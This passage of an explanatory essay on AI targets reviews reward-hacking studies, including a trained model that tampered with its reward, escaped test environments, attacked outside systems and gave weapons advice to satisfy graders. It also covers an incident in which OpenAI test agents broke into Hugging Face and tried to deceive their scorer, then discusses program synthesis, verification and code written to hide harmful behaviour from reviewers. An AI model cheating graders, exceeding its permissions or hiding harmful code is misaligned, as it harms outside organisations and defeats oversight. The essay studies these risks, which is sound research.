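CoinRun is also weak evidence that trained networks have inner targets. The agent behaved as if it wanted to reach the right-hand end, but a network that did no internal search and had only a strong tendency to move right would behave the same way. Such a network would not be an optimiser in the strict sense. The experiment shows that correct rewards do not guarantee the intended behaviour in new conditions, but determining whether the network had a target would require examining its internals.

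### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

More recent work is about reward hacking, in which a language model gets a reward by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. For example, a model that should write a working program might tamper with the tests that check it. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model that learned such cheats while training on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations.

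Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with open models at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They gave programming problems with three deliberate loopholes to two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In another, the model had already been trained on about 70,000 artificial documents that described them.

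All four models learned to cheat under most settings in the version with prompts, but only the Olmo models learned to cheat from the documents alone. In the runs where documents led to cheating, the overall misalignment score ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%, and most of the rise came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague. One small Olmo model failed that test 65% of the time. But a comparison model with no loopholes to exploit also became more misaligned, which makes the increase harder to attribute to cheating. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompts, the largest GPT-OSS model became significantly less misaligned. Golechha and colleagues conclude that their training led consistently to cheating but not consistently to broader misalignment.

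They also found that two of the four models became more misaligned after training on the documents, before any reward training. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, had found a similar effect on cheating itself. Their documents discussed Claude's supposed tendency to cheat without demonstrating it, and training on them could raise or lower the rate of cheating. Hu and colleagues describe this work as preliminary. If the result holds up, developers can influence what a model pursues through their choice of documents as well as through rewards. It also means that two models trained with identical rewards may end up pursuing different things because they were trained on different documents.

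The most dramatic result comes from *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, August 2026). The researchers trained a model in the class of Anthropic's large Opus models, at scale, on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew had loopholes. They consider this a plausible stand-in for a normal training run in which nobody had worked hard to prevent cheating.

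Besides cheating on its exercises, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its test environment in simulated security evaluations and attacked other organisations' systems to steal an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack. This comparison is the most valuable part of the experiment because it ties the change to the training.

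However, Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in evaluations with no clear grader and no rewarded way to misbehave. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. They describe it as seeking reward within each episode, and one of the project's researchers said it would be very hard to tell from ordinary alignment evaluations that anything was wrong.

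This supports premise 2 in one respect. A model that cares about doing tasks properly and a model that cares about pleasing graders can behave alike whenever no grader is in view, so we can't infer from good behaviour in such tests what a model will do elsewhere. The model trained in the 80 environments was also never specifically taught to attack outside organisations, but being rewarded for cheating on particular tasks made it willing to go much further.

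In another respect, Hacker-Opus fits the evolution story badly. Humans ended up wanting things that only happened to go along with spreading their genes, whereas Hacker-Opus seems to have acquired a goal very close to what its training measured. The rewards were faulty, so much of this failure comes from the outer problem of stating the right target, which designed optimisers also face. Better rewards might have prevented it, but the same researcher warned that cheating is very hard to remove from large amounts of reinforcement learning, and expects this to become harder as models get smarter.

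### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on security exercises broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI let researchers from Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what they found.

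METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand the program that scored the exercises, rather than to steal the answers. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60% were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and roughly 30% were after solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Many exercises were impossible to solve in the permitted way, and agents that realised this looked for another way to get a passing score. They often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them.

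The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, so they put much of their effort into deceiving it. OpenAI had no such check in place, and the answers the agents had worked out would have earned full marks.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in these findings. The researchers had six days on site and more than a thousand very long records, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, and ran on a model that had taken part in the incident. METR did not have time to check the classification of motives carefully, and thinks the line between the two main motives is blurred. Nearly all of the sampled agents (97) showed some interest in the scorer, and 89 showed some interest in solutions or other agents' records.

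The case shows that training had not made these agents reliably aim to do the exercise within its rules. They pursued a passing score, or what they expected to produce one, at the expense of what the testers wanted. This fits premise 1 closely and is at least consistent with premise 2.

The agents' behaviour does not show what target, if any, the networks represent internally. An agent's written reasoning is also behaviour, and it may not describe the process that chose the action. A simple desire for a high score does not explain everything the agents did either. Some risked failing their own exercises to get information for others, which an agent interested only in its own score would have no reason to do. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to cooperate in certain cases, but METR did not investigate whether this was the cause.

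Premise 2 is a claim about training, but METR's remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Although Qi and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's training runs, they found that Hacker-Opus behaved similarly in a simulation based on the incident. They tentatively conclude that cheating during training is a plausible risk factor for such attacks.

METR has called for investigations that would try to trace misbehaviour to the particular training runs that reinforced it and establish whether it emerged suddenly, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If OpenAI's runs rewarded cheating, the agents learned roughly what they were rewarded for, and the fault lies largely in the target that people set. If the runs rewarded only honest work and the agents still misbehaved, premise 2 would have much stronger support.

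## Program synthesis: optimisers written as readable code

Program synthesis is one way to avoid hidden targets. It searches for a program, which people can read before they run it, whereas training searches for the weights of a network. A synthesiser needs a language that defines the possible programs, a specification or some examples, a search method, and a check that accepts or rejects each candidate.

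### Finding a two-step program

Suppose a language has three operations on a number: `double`, `add1` and `square`. A program is any sequence of them. To find a program that turns 2 into 5, we use enumeration, which means trying every program in order of length.

The one-step programs turn 2 into 4, 3 and 4, so they all fail. Here are the results of the nine two-step programs:

| First step | then `double` | then `add1` | then `square` |
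|---|---|---|---|
| `double` | 8 | 5 | 16 |
| `add1` | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| `square` | 8 | 5 | 16 |

Two programs pass, because doubling and squaring both turn 2 into 4. A second example, in which 3 should become 10, leaves only `square, add1`, since `double, add1` gives 7. With just the first example, the two programs were in the same position as the maze agents that had only seen red doors. But anyone who reads the programs can see that they differ, find an input for which they give different outputs, and ask which output is wanted.

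Enumeration soon becomes impractical, because a language with k operations has kⁿ programs of length n, and a useful language has many more than three operations. The last column is based on a computer that checks a million programs per second.

| Length | Programs with 3 operations | Programs with 20 operations | Time to check the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243 | 3.2 million | 3 seconds |
| 10 | 59,049 | 10 trillion | 4 months |
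| 20 | 3.5 billion | 10²⁶ | 3 trillion years |

For decades, people made program synthesis work by designing a small language for each kind of task, and often a special search method. Microsoft Excel includes a synthesiser of this sort for editing text. If a user shows such a system that "Alan Turing" should become "A.T.", it can infer a program that turns "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.".

### DreamCoder's growing library

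Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a system that builds its own special-purpose language. They estimate the cost of a search as roughly

breadth^depth

where depth is the size of the program and breadth is the number of plausible operations at each step. DreamCoder reduces both by repeating three phases:

1. It searches for programs that solve a batch of tasks.
2. It rewrites the solutions to expose fragments they have in common, and adds the most useful fragments to its library as new operations. Later programs can then be shorter.
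3. It trains a neural network to predict which operations a task will need. Half of the training material comes from tasks it has already solved and half from problems it makes up by running random programs from the library.

In one set of tasks on lists of numbers, the system first learned to filter a list, then used filtering to find the largest element, and used that to find the nth largest. It could then sort a list by taking the nth largest element for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The sorting program has five function calls, and the system found it in less than ten minutes. The same program written in the original operations has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years.

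A rough calculation shows how much the library can shrink the search. With 10 basic operations, there are 10³² possible programs of 32 calls. Adding 20 library routines gives 30 choices per call, but if the routines shorten the program to five calls, there are only about 24 million possibilities. If the network narrows each choice to five likely routines, about 3,000 remain.

With a ten-minute limit, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition before learning and 79.6% afterwards. With the competition's larger computing budget, it solved 84.3%, slightly more than the best entrant. It also learned 93% of a set of 60 physical laws and identities from numerical data, after first building vector operations and a general inverse-square law that it used for both gravity and electric force.

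Ellis and colleagues call the libraries interpretable, and the sorting example supports the claim. Each routine was a short piece of code built from simpler ones, though people still had to inspect it to find out what it did, as we would expect from Wentworth's argument about labels.

DreamCoder also shows how an opaque component can help without anyone having to trust it. The network only guides the search for programs. If it guides the search poorly, the search takes longer or fails, but a program that gets the examples wrong still won't pass the check. When several programs fit the examples, the network partly influences which one the search finds, so the check has to cover whatever people care about.

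### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

A language model can suggest whole programs in an ordinary language such as Python, so there is no need to start from a tiny language. FunSearch, the evolutionary system behind the bin-packing rules c12 and c14, works this way. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch's language model as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs with occasional interesting ideas.

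Their best-known result concerns cap sets. Take points with n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these points in which no three lie on a line, counting lines that leave one side of the grid and re-enter on the other. A three-by-three grid has a cap set of four points. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and trying every collection is out of the question. The researchers wrote this simple loop:

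```
start with an empty set
take the points in order of priority, highest first:
    add the point unless it completes a line
return the set
```

FunSearch only had to find a good function for assigning the priorities. It found one that gives a set of 512 points, larger than any previously known in eight dimensions, but only 4 of 140 runs succeeded.

This division of labour is a good example of building an optimiser from understood parts. Anyone can work out from the loop that the result will be a valid cap set, whatever priorities the evolved function assigns. As long as the function only returns a number, the worst it can do is make the set small. Similarly, a poor heuristic in A* can make the path longer but can never send it through a wall.

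Reading the programs also helped researchers improve their results. In a related problem about combining small cap sets into large ones, Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that the code treated four groups of three coordinates symmetrically. Restricting the search to solutions with this symmetry made much larger cases feasible. The original program had raised the known lower bound on how fast cap sets grow from 2.2180 to 2.2184 per dimension, and the restricted search raised it to 2.2202. A trained network that output the same points would not have revealed this symmetry to them. However, Herrmann and Pallez learned very little from reading c14, so how much people learn from FunSearch's code varies from program to program.

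AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines, whereas FunSearch evolves a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). A user marks the blocks that the system may change and supplies an evaluation function. Language models then propose edits, each specifying a passage to find and its replacement. AlphaEvolve needs only a few thousand samples, while FunSearch needed millions.

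AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement for this case on the method Volker Strassen published in 1969. The researchers also tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, where it matched the best known constructions in about 75% of cases and improved on them in about 20%. Within Google, it found a better rule for scheduling work in data centres and sped up the training of the language model it runs on.

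For some of these problems, AlphaEvolve writes an optimiser. Novikov and colleagues suspect that when a problem's solutions are highly symmetric, it works best to evolve a short program that constructs one directly, and that otherwise it works better to evolve a search algorithm made for that problem, which then looks for a solution within a fixed computing budget. This search algorithm is a new optimiser, and its target is written in its source code.

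Readability is optional in AlphaEvolve. A user can have a language model grade each program for simplicity, then either include the grade among the program's scores or discard programs that fail. Without a check like this, AlphaEvolve selects for whatever the evaluation function measures.

### What the later systems evolve

Several open-source systems soon followed, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, so reaching those results no longer requires one company's private software.

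*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) classified every edit in 121 runs of four such agents on mathematical problems and programming contests. The most common edits adjusted numerical constants. Edits that changed a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise the score, but the agents spent less effort on them. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier.

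To see how much of the progress came from tuning alone, the researchers took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned their constants with a standard optimisation method, allowing 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program did at least as well as the best program from the entire run.

This affects how well people can understand the results. In the mathematical runs, the best program was typically about a third longer than the starting program and had 70% more numerical constants. A person can read a constant such as the 0.97 in c12, but often the only reason for its value is that it scored well. Neighbouring values may do almost as well, and nobody can tell from the code when the chosen value will stop working.

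Writing a solution as code also doesn't guarantee that it will work on new cases. For the programming contests, Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs on private tests not used in the search. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its score on the public tests had gone up. The outer problem of stating the right target also remains. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering unstated constraints they had to write down before it would produce valid solutions.

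### Skalse's proposal

These systems use an opaque language model to write programs for well-defined problems. In *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, AI safety researcher Joar Skalse proposed using such models to write AI systems too.

He starts by contrasting mathematical proofs with chess moves. A reader can check a proof line by line, so it doesn't matter whether its author is honest or competent. But to know that a chess move is good, we must either trust the player or be strong enough at chess to judge it ourselves. Many of the things people want from AI, such as business decisions or engineering designs, are more like chess moves.

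Someone who can't check an output has to trust the network that produced it or the training that produced the network, and both are hard to trust. Skalse suggests having the untrusted network write a readable program, which people verify before using it to produce the output. A chess player, for example, would then rely on a move because they had checked the program that chose it.

Skalse's main example is medical advice. Developers can train a language model not to recommend homeopathy and test it thoroughly, but they can't try every input. If the model instead writes an expert system, meaning a program that applies explicit rules, developers might be able to verify that the program won't recommend homeopathy for any input. He thought GPT-4 could already write a decent medical expert system with a little direction.

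One commenter objected that writing such a program for general intelligence would take general intelligence, and would probably be much harder than training a network. Brains and neural networks are the only examples of intelligence we have, and both are large and messy. Skalse agreed that whoever wrote the program would have to be very capable, but said the purpose was to get a system people could trust, not to avoid building a powerful one. He also accepted that the messiness was probably real, though nobody knows how far it goes. He argued that if no understandable program can do a chief executive's job, then nobody will fully understand a network that does the job either.

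This argument is a strong reply to anyone who hopes to understand a trained network completely, since a complete explanation of the network would amount to an understandable program. Another commenter went further, arguing that writing and explaining some program that does the task can be no harder than explaining a given network, because an explained network is already such a program. It is probably easier, because you can choose a clear design. But the argument doesn't apply to people who want only a partial understanding.

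Other commenters doubted that the programs would be any good. Interesting tasks have many edge cases, and one reader expected a pile of special rules to be less robust than a modest network trained on GPT-4's answers. Skalse had no counterexample. He thought that the main trouble with older expert systems was the labour they took, and that language models would change this. IBM's Watson took a large team four years, but many models working together might put 1,000 years' worth of work into a program over a weekend. That work would produce more rules, but it might not stop them interacting in unexpected ways, which was the reader's worry.

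A related difficulty is that a strong chess program may have to value some odd feature of a position only because positions with that feature tend to lead to wins. Skalse didn't mind rules of the form "do this because it usually works", provided that people can understand what "this" is. He also expected some tasks to need a few opaque components.

The most important objection was that people couldn't safely use an opaque and possibly unsafe network to write the code. Skalse answered that in theory the network's safety doesn't matter, because people check the program independently. In practice, he conceded, it would have to be aligned well enough to write code without hiding harmful behaviour that reviewers could miss. He expected this to be easier than aligning an independent agent, since writing software is a short, bounded task that requires no lasting goals. This is still a large concession,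 because unless the review is good enough to catch deliberate deception, reviewers need some trust in the network, whereas someone checking a proof needn't trust its author at all.

### Constructability

Gédéon and Segerie (2024), in *From Deep Learning to Constructability*, turned a similar idea into a way of developing software. In their scheme, mistakes lead to changes in plain code instead of weight updates. A language model proposes each change as a pull request, the standard way for programmers to submit a change for review before it becomes part of a program. Reviewers can see which lines changed and why, and can reject the change.

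As precautions, they would have developers confine the model that writes the code, test every feature heavily, and try the system in simulation before using it. They cite SQLite, a widely used database program with about 590 lines of tests for each line of code, as evidence that software can become very reliable without formal proof. They also prefer many narrow systems to one general agent. A household robot might have separate code for washing dishes and for walking the dog, and no code for anything dangerous.

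Gédéon and Segerie's precedents include Stockfish, which programmers made superhuman at chess before it used any neural network, and Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing its own skills as code. Voyager adds skills as it plays, whereas Gédéon and Segerie would have people approve the whole program before it runs and delete skills such as fighting humans.

The size of the code is a concern. They estimate that a person who learned one concept a minute for 20 years would acquire about 10 million concepts. At ten lines each, these would take 100 million lines of code, which they say is about as much as macOS has. Reading it all at 200 lines an hour would take about 250 working years, which is feasible for a large company. Reviewers would also have to work out how the parts behave together.

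The prototype was much more modest. Its task was to tell whether a photograph showed a flower of one particular class from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. Gédéon and Segerie wrote down how the parts compose: petals and a central disk make a flower head. They used an existing tool to divide each image into segments, and trained very small networks to recognise the parts. The flower-head detector reached 85% accuracy. The full system reached 76% on a test set in which half of the images showed the flower, while an ordinary small network trained directly on the task reached 92%. (A reader's comment quotes the figure as 79%, apparently from an earlier version.)

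The design scored above the 50% expected from guessing, but it made about three times as many errors as the ordinary network. It was also only partly plain code, because trained networks still processed the images. One commenter asked for a demonstration with text, such as guaranteeing some property of how parents and children interact in stories written by a small model. The best-known follow-up is a talk, Segerie and Gedeon's *Constructability* (2026), whose recording appeared in a February 2026 listing for the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars. No larger prototype seems to have followed.

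### Code that only looks innocent

Gédéon and Segerie's working hypothesis was that they could neglect the risk of deep deception by the model that writes the code. Commenters pointed them to the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write clear, ordinary-looking programs that secretly do something harmful. A reviewer can reject unreadable code, such as the contest entries in the LINT experiment. Underhanded programs are more dangerous because a reviewer can follow every line and still approve them.

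Malicious code is often best disguised as an honest mistake. As one commenter observed, reviewers who want to exclude all malicious code must therefore exclude all bugs. Ordinary testing is a weak defence, because someone who knows how the tests work can make the harmful behaviour depend on a condition the tests never produce.

The commenter's remedy was to restrict what the code may contain. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory has rules of this kind for programs in C. Every loop that is meant to end must have a maximum number of repetitions that a checking tool can confirm. Functions may not call themselves, directly or indirectly, and a program may not request more memory after startup. A checker can decide whether programs that follow rules like these will finish, although no checker can do so for every possible program.

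A* can meet the rules with small changes. The maze from the beginning has nine open cells, and with the row-and-column heuristic A* never needs to explore a cell twice, so the programmer can limit the main loop to nine repetitions and reserve memory for nine cells. A checker could then confirm that the search always finishes and never runs out of space. However, it would also approve the same code with the wrong goal cell. Restrictive rules rule out many of the ways code could hide harmful behaviour and make the rest easier to inspect, but they do not specify which behaviour is harmful.

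### What a formal proof would add

A formal proof can show that a program meets a specification on every input. For the two earlier programs that turn 2 into 5, the specification might be that the output is never negative. The square of a real number is at least 0, so `square, add1` returns at least 1 for every real input. The program `double, add1` fails because it turns −3 into −5, but tests on positive numbers alone would not reveal this.

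A proof in a suitable formal language also restores the asymmetry that Skalse wanted. Finding the proof may require great intelligence, but a small program can check each step mechanically, so people need to trust only the checker. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that powerful AI systems supply such proofs along with the code they write. A deceptive model could still hide something in the code, but not anything that violates the specification.

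*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general framework with three components: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic.

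Such a guarantee can fail in practice even when the proof is correct. Skalse's medical program might come with a proof that it never recommends anything on a list of homeopathic remedies, but it could recommend a remedy sold under a name missing from the list and still satisfy the specification. Another proof might show that a program never prescribes more than a safe dose for the patient's weight in kilograms. If a nurse enters the weight in pounds, the proof still holds, but the patient gets more than twice the right dose.

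Simple arithmetic shows how much these gaps matter. Let ε be the proven limit on the probability of harm when the world model and specification are right, and let δ be the probability that one of them is wrong in a way that matters. Then

probability of harm ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a hundred, the total limit is just over one in a hundred. Proving an ε a thousand times smaller would hardly change that total. Nobody can prove a value for δ in the same way, because the proof would need another model of the world, which might also be wrong.

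Critics of the approach therefore focus on the world model. Gédéon and Segerie think formal proofs are often unreliable because the model must be very detailed and extremely close to reality. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that strong guarantees about the physical world would need models and measurements that nobody has for something as complicated as the human body. Defenders can reply that engineers certify bridges and aircraft with imperfect models, and that a written model at least gives critics something definite to correct. Making a model easier to correct is a good reason to write its assumptions down, but engineers learned which simplifications were safe from many earlier bridges and aircraft, and they have no such record for systems more capable than themselves.

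In 2026 formal proof is most useful where the specification is exact and the world model is trivial or unnecessary. Mathematics is the clearest case. Google Research's *AI as a research partner*, on AlphaEvolve's work in theoretical computer science, says that an AI-generated discovery needs either a proof that a computer can check or an expert to certify it. Anyone can check the 48-multiplication method by algebra without knowing how AlphaEvolve found it. Circuit design can come close, because an existing circuit can serve as the specification for a simpler one. AlphaEvolve found such a simplification for Google's AI chips. But nobody could begin to prove the flower detector correct, because nobody knows how to specify which arrangements of pixels show a flower.

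## Neurosymbolic systems: explicit structure with trained pieces

A neurosymbolic system uses trained networks for tasks such as recognising a flower, and code or logic written by people for the rest. Its designers hope to understand the overall structure even if some pieces are opaque.

Suppose the maze from the beginning arrives as a photograph instead of a map. A neurosymbolic system could handle it in three steps:

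1. A trained network labels each of the 12 squares in the photograph as floor, wall, start or goal.
2. A world model, written as code, predicts the effect of each move. If the next square is a wall or lies off the map, the robot stays where it is. Otherwise it moves there.
3. A* searches through these predictions for the cheapest path to the goal.

People understand these pieces to very different degrees:

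| Piece | Readable | Function known | Behaviour derivable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained labeller | No | Partly: the labels have an agreed meaning, but nobody can say when they will be wrong | No, tests give only an error rate |
| World model | Yes | Yes, including that it fails if the floor is slippery | Yes |
| A* | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For the whole system, people can prove only that if every label is right, the robot takes a shortest path. If the network labels 99% of squares correctly and its errors are independent, it gets all 12 right about 89% of the time. With 100 squares, that falls to 37%.

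The structure still helps engineers diagnose failures. If the robot drives into a wall, they can check the labels to see which one was wrong. A single network trained to turn photographs directly into movements has no such labels to check.

### Fitting a program with trained parts

In the maze system, people wrote the program and used training only for the labeller. Neurosymbolic program synthesis automates both jobs. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Chaudhuri, 2025) describes a program as a pair (α, θ), where α is its structure and θ is the list of numbers inside it, including any network weights. Finding both is difficult because α changes in jumps and θ changes smoothly, so they need different kinds of search.

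The simplest method generates one structure after another and trains the parameters of each by gradient descent. The HOUDINI system does this with a library of small networks. It checks types before training, so it never trains a program that feeds an image into a component that takes a number.

Gradient descent has trouble with a line such as `if distance < t`. Moving t from 5 to 5.01 usually changes none of the program's answers, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show whether to raise or lower t. A common remedy is relaxation, which replaces the hard choice with a blend. At a distance of 4.8, the relaxed program might take 60% of its output from one branch and 40% from the other, and a small change in t shifts those percentages.

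In distillation, engineers train an ordinary network to do the task, then search for a program that imitates it. This suits tasks with long sequences of actions, because copying a finished policy is much easier than discovering a good one. A method called PROPEL repeats a cycle in which it adds a network to a program, trains the network, and finds a new program that imitates their sum.

The most elegant method in Chaudhuri's survey is NEAR, which runs A* on programs instead of places. It looks for the program with the lowest total of

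s(α) + ζ(α, θ)

where s is a charge for each piece of structure, so that simpler programs cost less, and ζ is the share of examples the program gets wrong. Each "place" in the search is a program with gaps in it. A* needs an estimate of the cost still to come, and NEAR gets one by putting networks in the gaps, training them, and measuring the error that remains. A flexible enough network can do at least as well as any code that could fill the gap, so this error should not overestimate the true remaining cost.

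In an example with invented numbers, the partial program `if (distance test) then ? else ?` has a structural cost of 0.03 so far and gets 10% of examples wrong with networks in the gaps, so its f is 0.13. Another partial program, which averages something over time, has a structural cost of 0.01 but an error of 30%, so its f is 0.31. NEAR continues from the first and completes it as a program with a structural cost of 0.05 and an error of 13%, for a total cost of 0.18. It can then stop, because no program built from the second should have a total cost below 0.31. Training may not find the best network, but if the resulting estimates are never more than ε too high, the total cost of the program NEAR returns is at most ε above that of the best one.

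Researchers used NEAR to recognise when one laboratory mouse is sniffing another. Roughly, the resulting program labels the behaviour as sniffing if the mice are close together or their accelerations are similar. It was 87% accurate, against 89% for a recurrent neural network. This description leaves out nine fitted numbers, so a reader can more easily tell which measurements matter than how close the mice, or how similar their accelerations, must be. The measurements have known meanings because researchers supplied distance and acceleration as inputs, so NEAR did not have to find the mice in the pixels.

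### Proofs that treat the network as arbitrary

An opaque network can sit inside a system with a proven property, provided that the proof doesn't depend on what the network does. Chaudhuri describes programs of this form:

```
if condition: use the hand-written rule
otherwise: use the network's choice
```

To verify one, researchers replace the network with an arbitrary choice and check that the program is safe whatever that choice is.

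For example, suppose a cart on a track must never pass the 100 mark, and its motor can move it at most 5 units per step. A written rule stops the cart whenever it is beyond 95, and a network controls it everywhere else. A move of up to 5 units from 95 or below can't take the cart past 100, so the cart is safe even if the network always picks the worst move. FunSearch's loop for building cap sets relies on the same idea, since no priority function can make it return an invalid set.

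However, the program needs the cart's position as input. If a trained network reads the position from a camera image and returns 94 when the cart is really at 98, the rule will allow a 5-unit move that takes the cart to 103. The proof would then guarantee only that the *estimated* position stays within bounds.

Researchers have mostly proved properties such as smoothness and stability for control policies, and some methods verify only the final, purely symbolic program. Chaudhuri also notes that, as in ordinary program synthesis, the number of possible programs is huge and the right specification is hard to write. He considers the approach applicable in principle, but not yet in practice, to answering open-ended questions about text or running robots in the real world.

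### World models written as code

A planner needs a world model, and writing one by hand would be tedious for anything more complex than a maze. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents OneLife, which writes a world model after a single attempt at the survival game Crafter. The player gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies, and many events depend on chance.

A language model plays the game once, with instructions to discover as many of its rules as possible but no score to aim for. (A player that moves at random dies too soon to see much.) A language model then proposes small laws that could explain each change in the game. Each law is a piece of code with a precondition, which determines when it applies, and an effect, which predicts one or a few details of the next state. A fight with a zombie, for instance, leads to one law about the player's health and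 another about the zombie's movement.

Several laws may predict the same detail, so OneLife combines them by multiplication:

p(v) ∝ Π φᵢ(v)^θᵢ

Here φᵢ(v) is the probability that law i gives to outcome v, and θᵢ is the law's weight, which OneLife fits by gradient descent. Suppose one law, in which zombies chase the player, gives an 80% chance of a move left and 20% of a move right. Another, in which zombies wander, gives 50% to each. With both weights at 1, the combined prediction is 80% left. Raising the weight of the chasing law to 2 makes it 94%, and lowering it to 0 makes it 50%, as if the law didn't exist. Only laws whose preconditions hold contribute to the prediction, so a fight doesn't change the weights of laws about crafting.

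Khan and colleagues tested whether the model ranked the true next state above false ones, and OneLife did better than a strong baseline in 16 of 23 scenarios. They also simulated different strategies entirely inside the model and could tell which were better, as planning requires.

People can read and edit each law, and they know what a variable such as the zombie's position refers to because the game defines it. But to make that possible, the researchers had to rebuild Crafter so that it gives OneLife a complete written description of the game's state, with no hidden variables and no images to interpret. Earlier work on Atari games similarly relied on a separate project that extracts the objects from each game. OneLife therefore shows that a computer can learn readable rules once somebody has supplied the symbols, but it does not solve the labeller's problem.

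The model also treats the details of the next state as independent, given the current state and action. Suppose a coin flip decided whether a zombie both lunged and wounded the player or did neither. Even at its best fit, OneLife would give a 25% chance to a lunge with no wound, which never happens, and a planner might make a plan that relies on that outcome.

WALL-E, a system from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, instead keeps a language model as the main predictor. It compares the model's predictions with what happens in the environment and turns the mismatches into coded rules that correct later predictions. This improves an opaque predictor where people have already seen it fail, but gives them little information about where it will fail next.

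The written structure can also be a procedure that calls a language model for one small step at a time. Conjecture, a London AI company, proposed this in 2023 under the name cognitive emulation. It wanted systems to reason in steps like a person's, with known limits on what each step could do, so that people could follow all of the reasoning. Conjecture later made the idea part of a broader plan for what it calls cognitive software. Limits on each step don't necessarily limit the whole system, because individually harmless answers can combine into a harmful plan.

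### Ruthenis's standalone world models

*Research Agenda* (2025), by the alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis, proposes a process for producing a much larger symbolic world model, one good enough to help with problems such as enhancing human intelligence or aligning AI. The model would have no goals and take no actions, and people would read it like a vast codebase or a physics textbook.

Ruthenis thinks such a model is possible because people already understand complicated things with very little working memory. They understand a body in terms of organs, organs in terms of tissues, and tissues in terms of cells, and each step is simple once they understand the one before. He concludes that the world must have this layered structure too. His argument draws on the natural abstractions hypothesis, which holds that the details of a system are roughly independent of one another once you know its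 high-level state. For example, if you know the temperature of a room, you learn almost nothing more about an air molecule on one side by measuring a molecule on the other.

To find the structure, he would look for the shortest description of a very large and varied dataset. In an example with invented figures, astronomers have recorded a million positions of planets, which take up 20 million bits. A network that reproduces them with 100,000 weights of 16 bits each takes 1.6 million bits. The law of gravity, with the planets' masses, starting positions and speeds, might take 10,000 bits, and it is also the description a physicist would want to read.

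Ruthenis would measure a description's length in a language people know, such as Python. The best description might use concepts nobody has thought of, but it would have to define them in that language first, and the shortest definitions should build up in simple steps. A neural network would be a long definition because every weight adds to its length.

His agenda does not require the search itself to be symbolic. He agrees that older symbolic methods learned badly, because it is hard to move gradually from a poor symbolic structure to a better one. Only the output has to be readable. He divides the remaining work into three problems:

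- **Learning abstractions.** Given many samples of low-level parts, such as cells, find the high-level thing they make up.
- **Recognising them again.** The same cells in your eye respond to a different object whenever you turn your head, so the link between parts and wholes keeps changing.
- **Sorting the data.** The process must find samples that belong together before it knows which abstractions exist.

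Ruthenis considered the theory for the first well developed, had not yet formalised the second, and had barely started on the third. He optimistically estimated that the whole project would take three to five years.

The appeal to human understanding is weaker than it looks, because people can explain how organs make up a body but not how they recognise a friend's face, a kind of task engineers now leave to networks. Ruthenis accepts that some human concepts may be open only to intuition, and says a model as understandable as our own would be good enough. A short description can also be hard to read, as FunSearch's c14 showed. Ruthenis expects some of this difficulty too, but thinks practical adjustments can deal with it.

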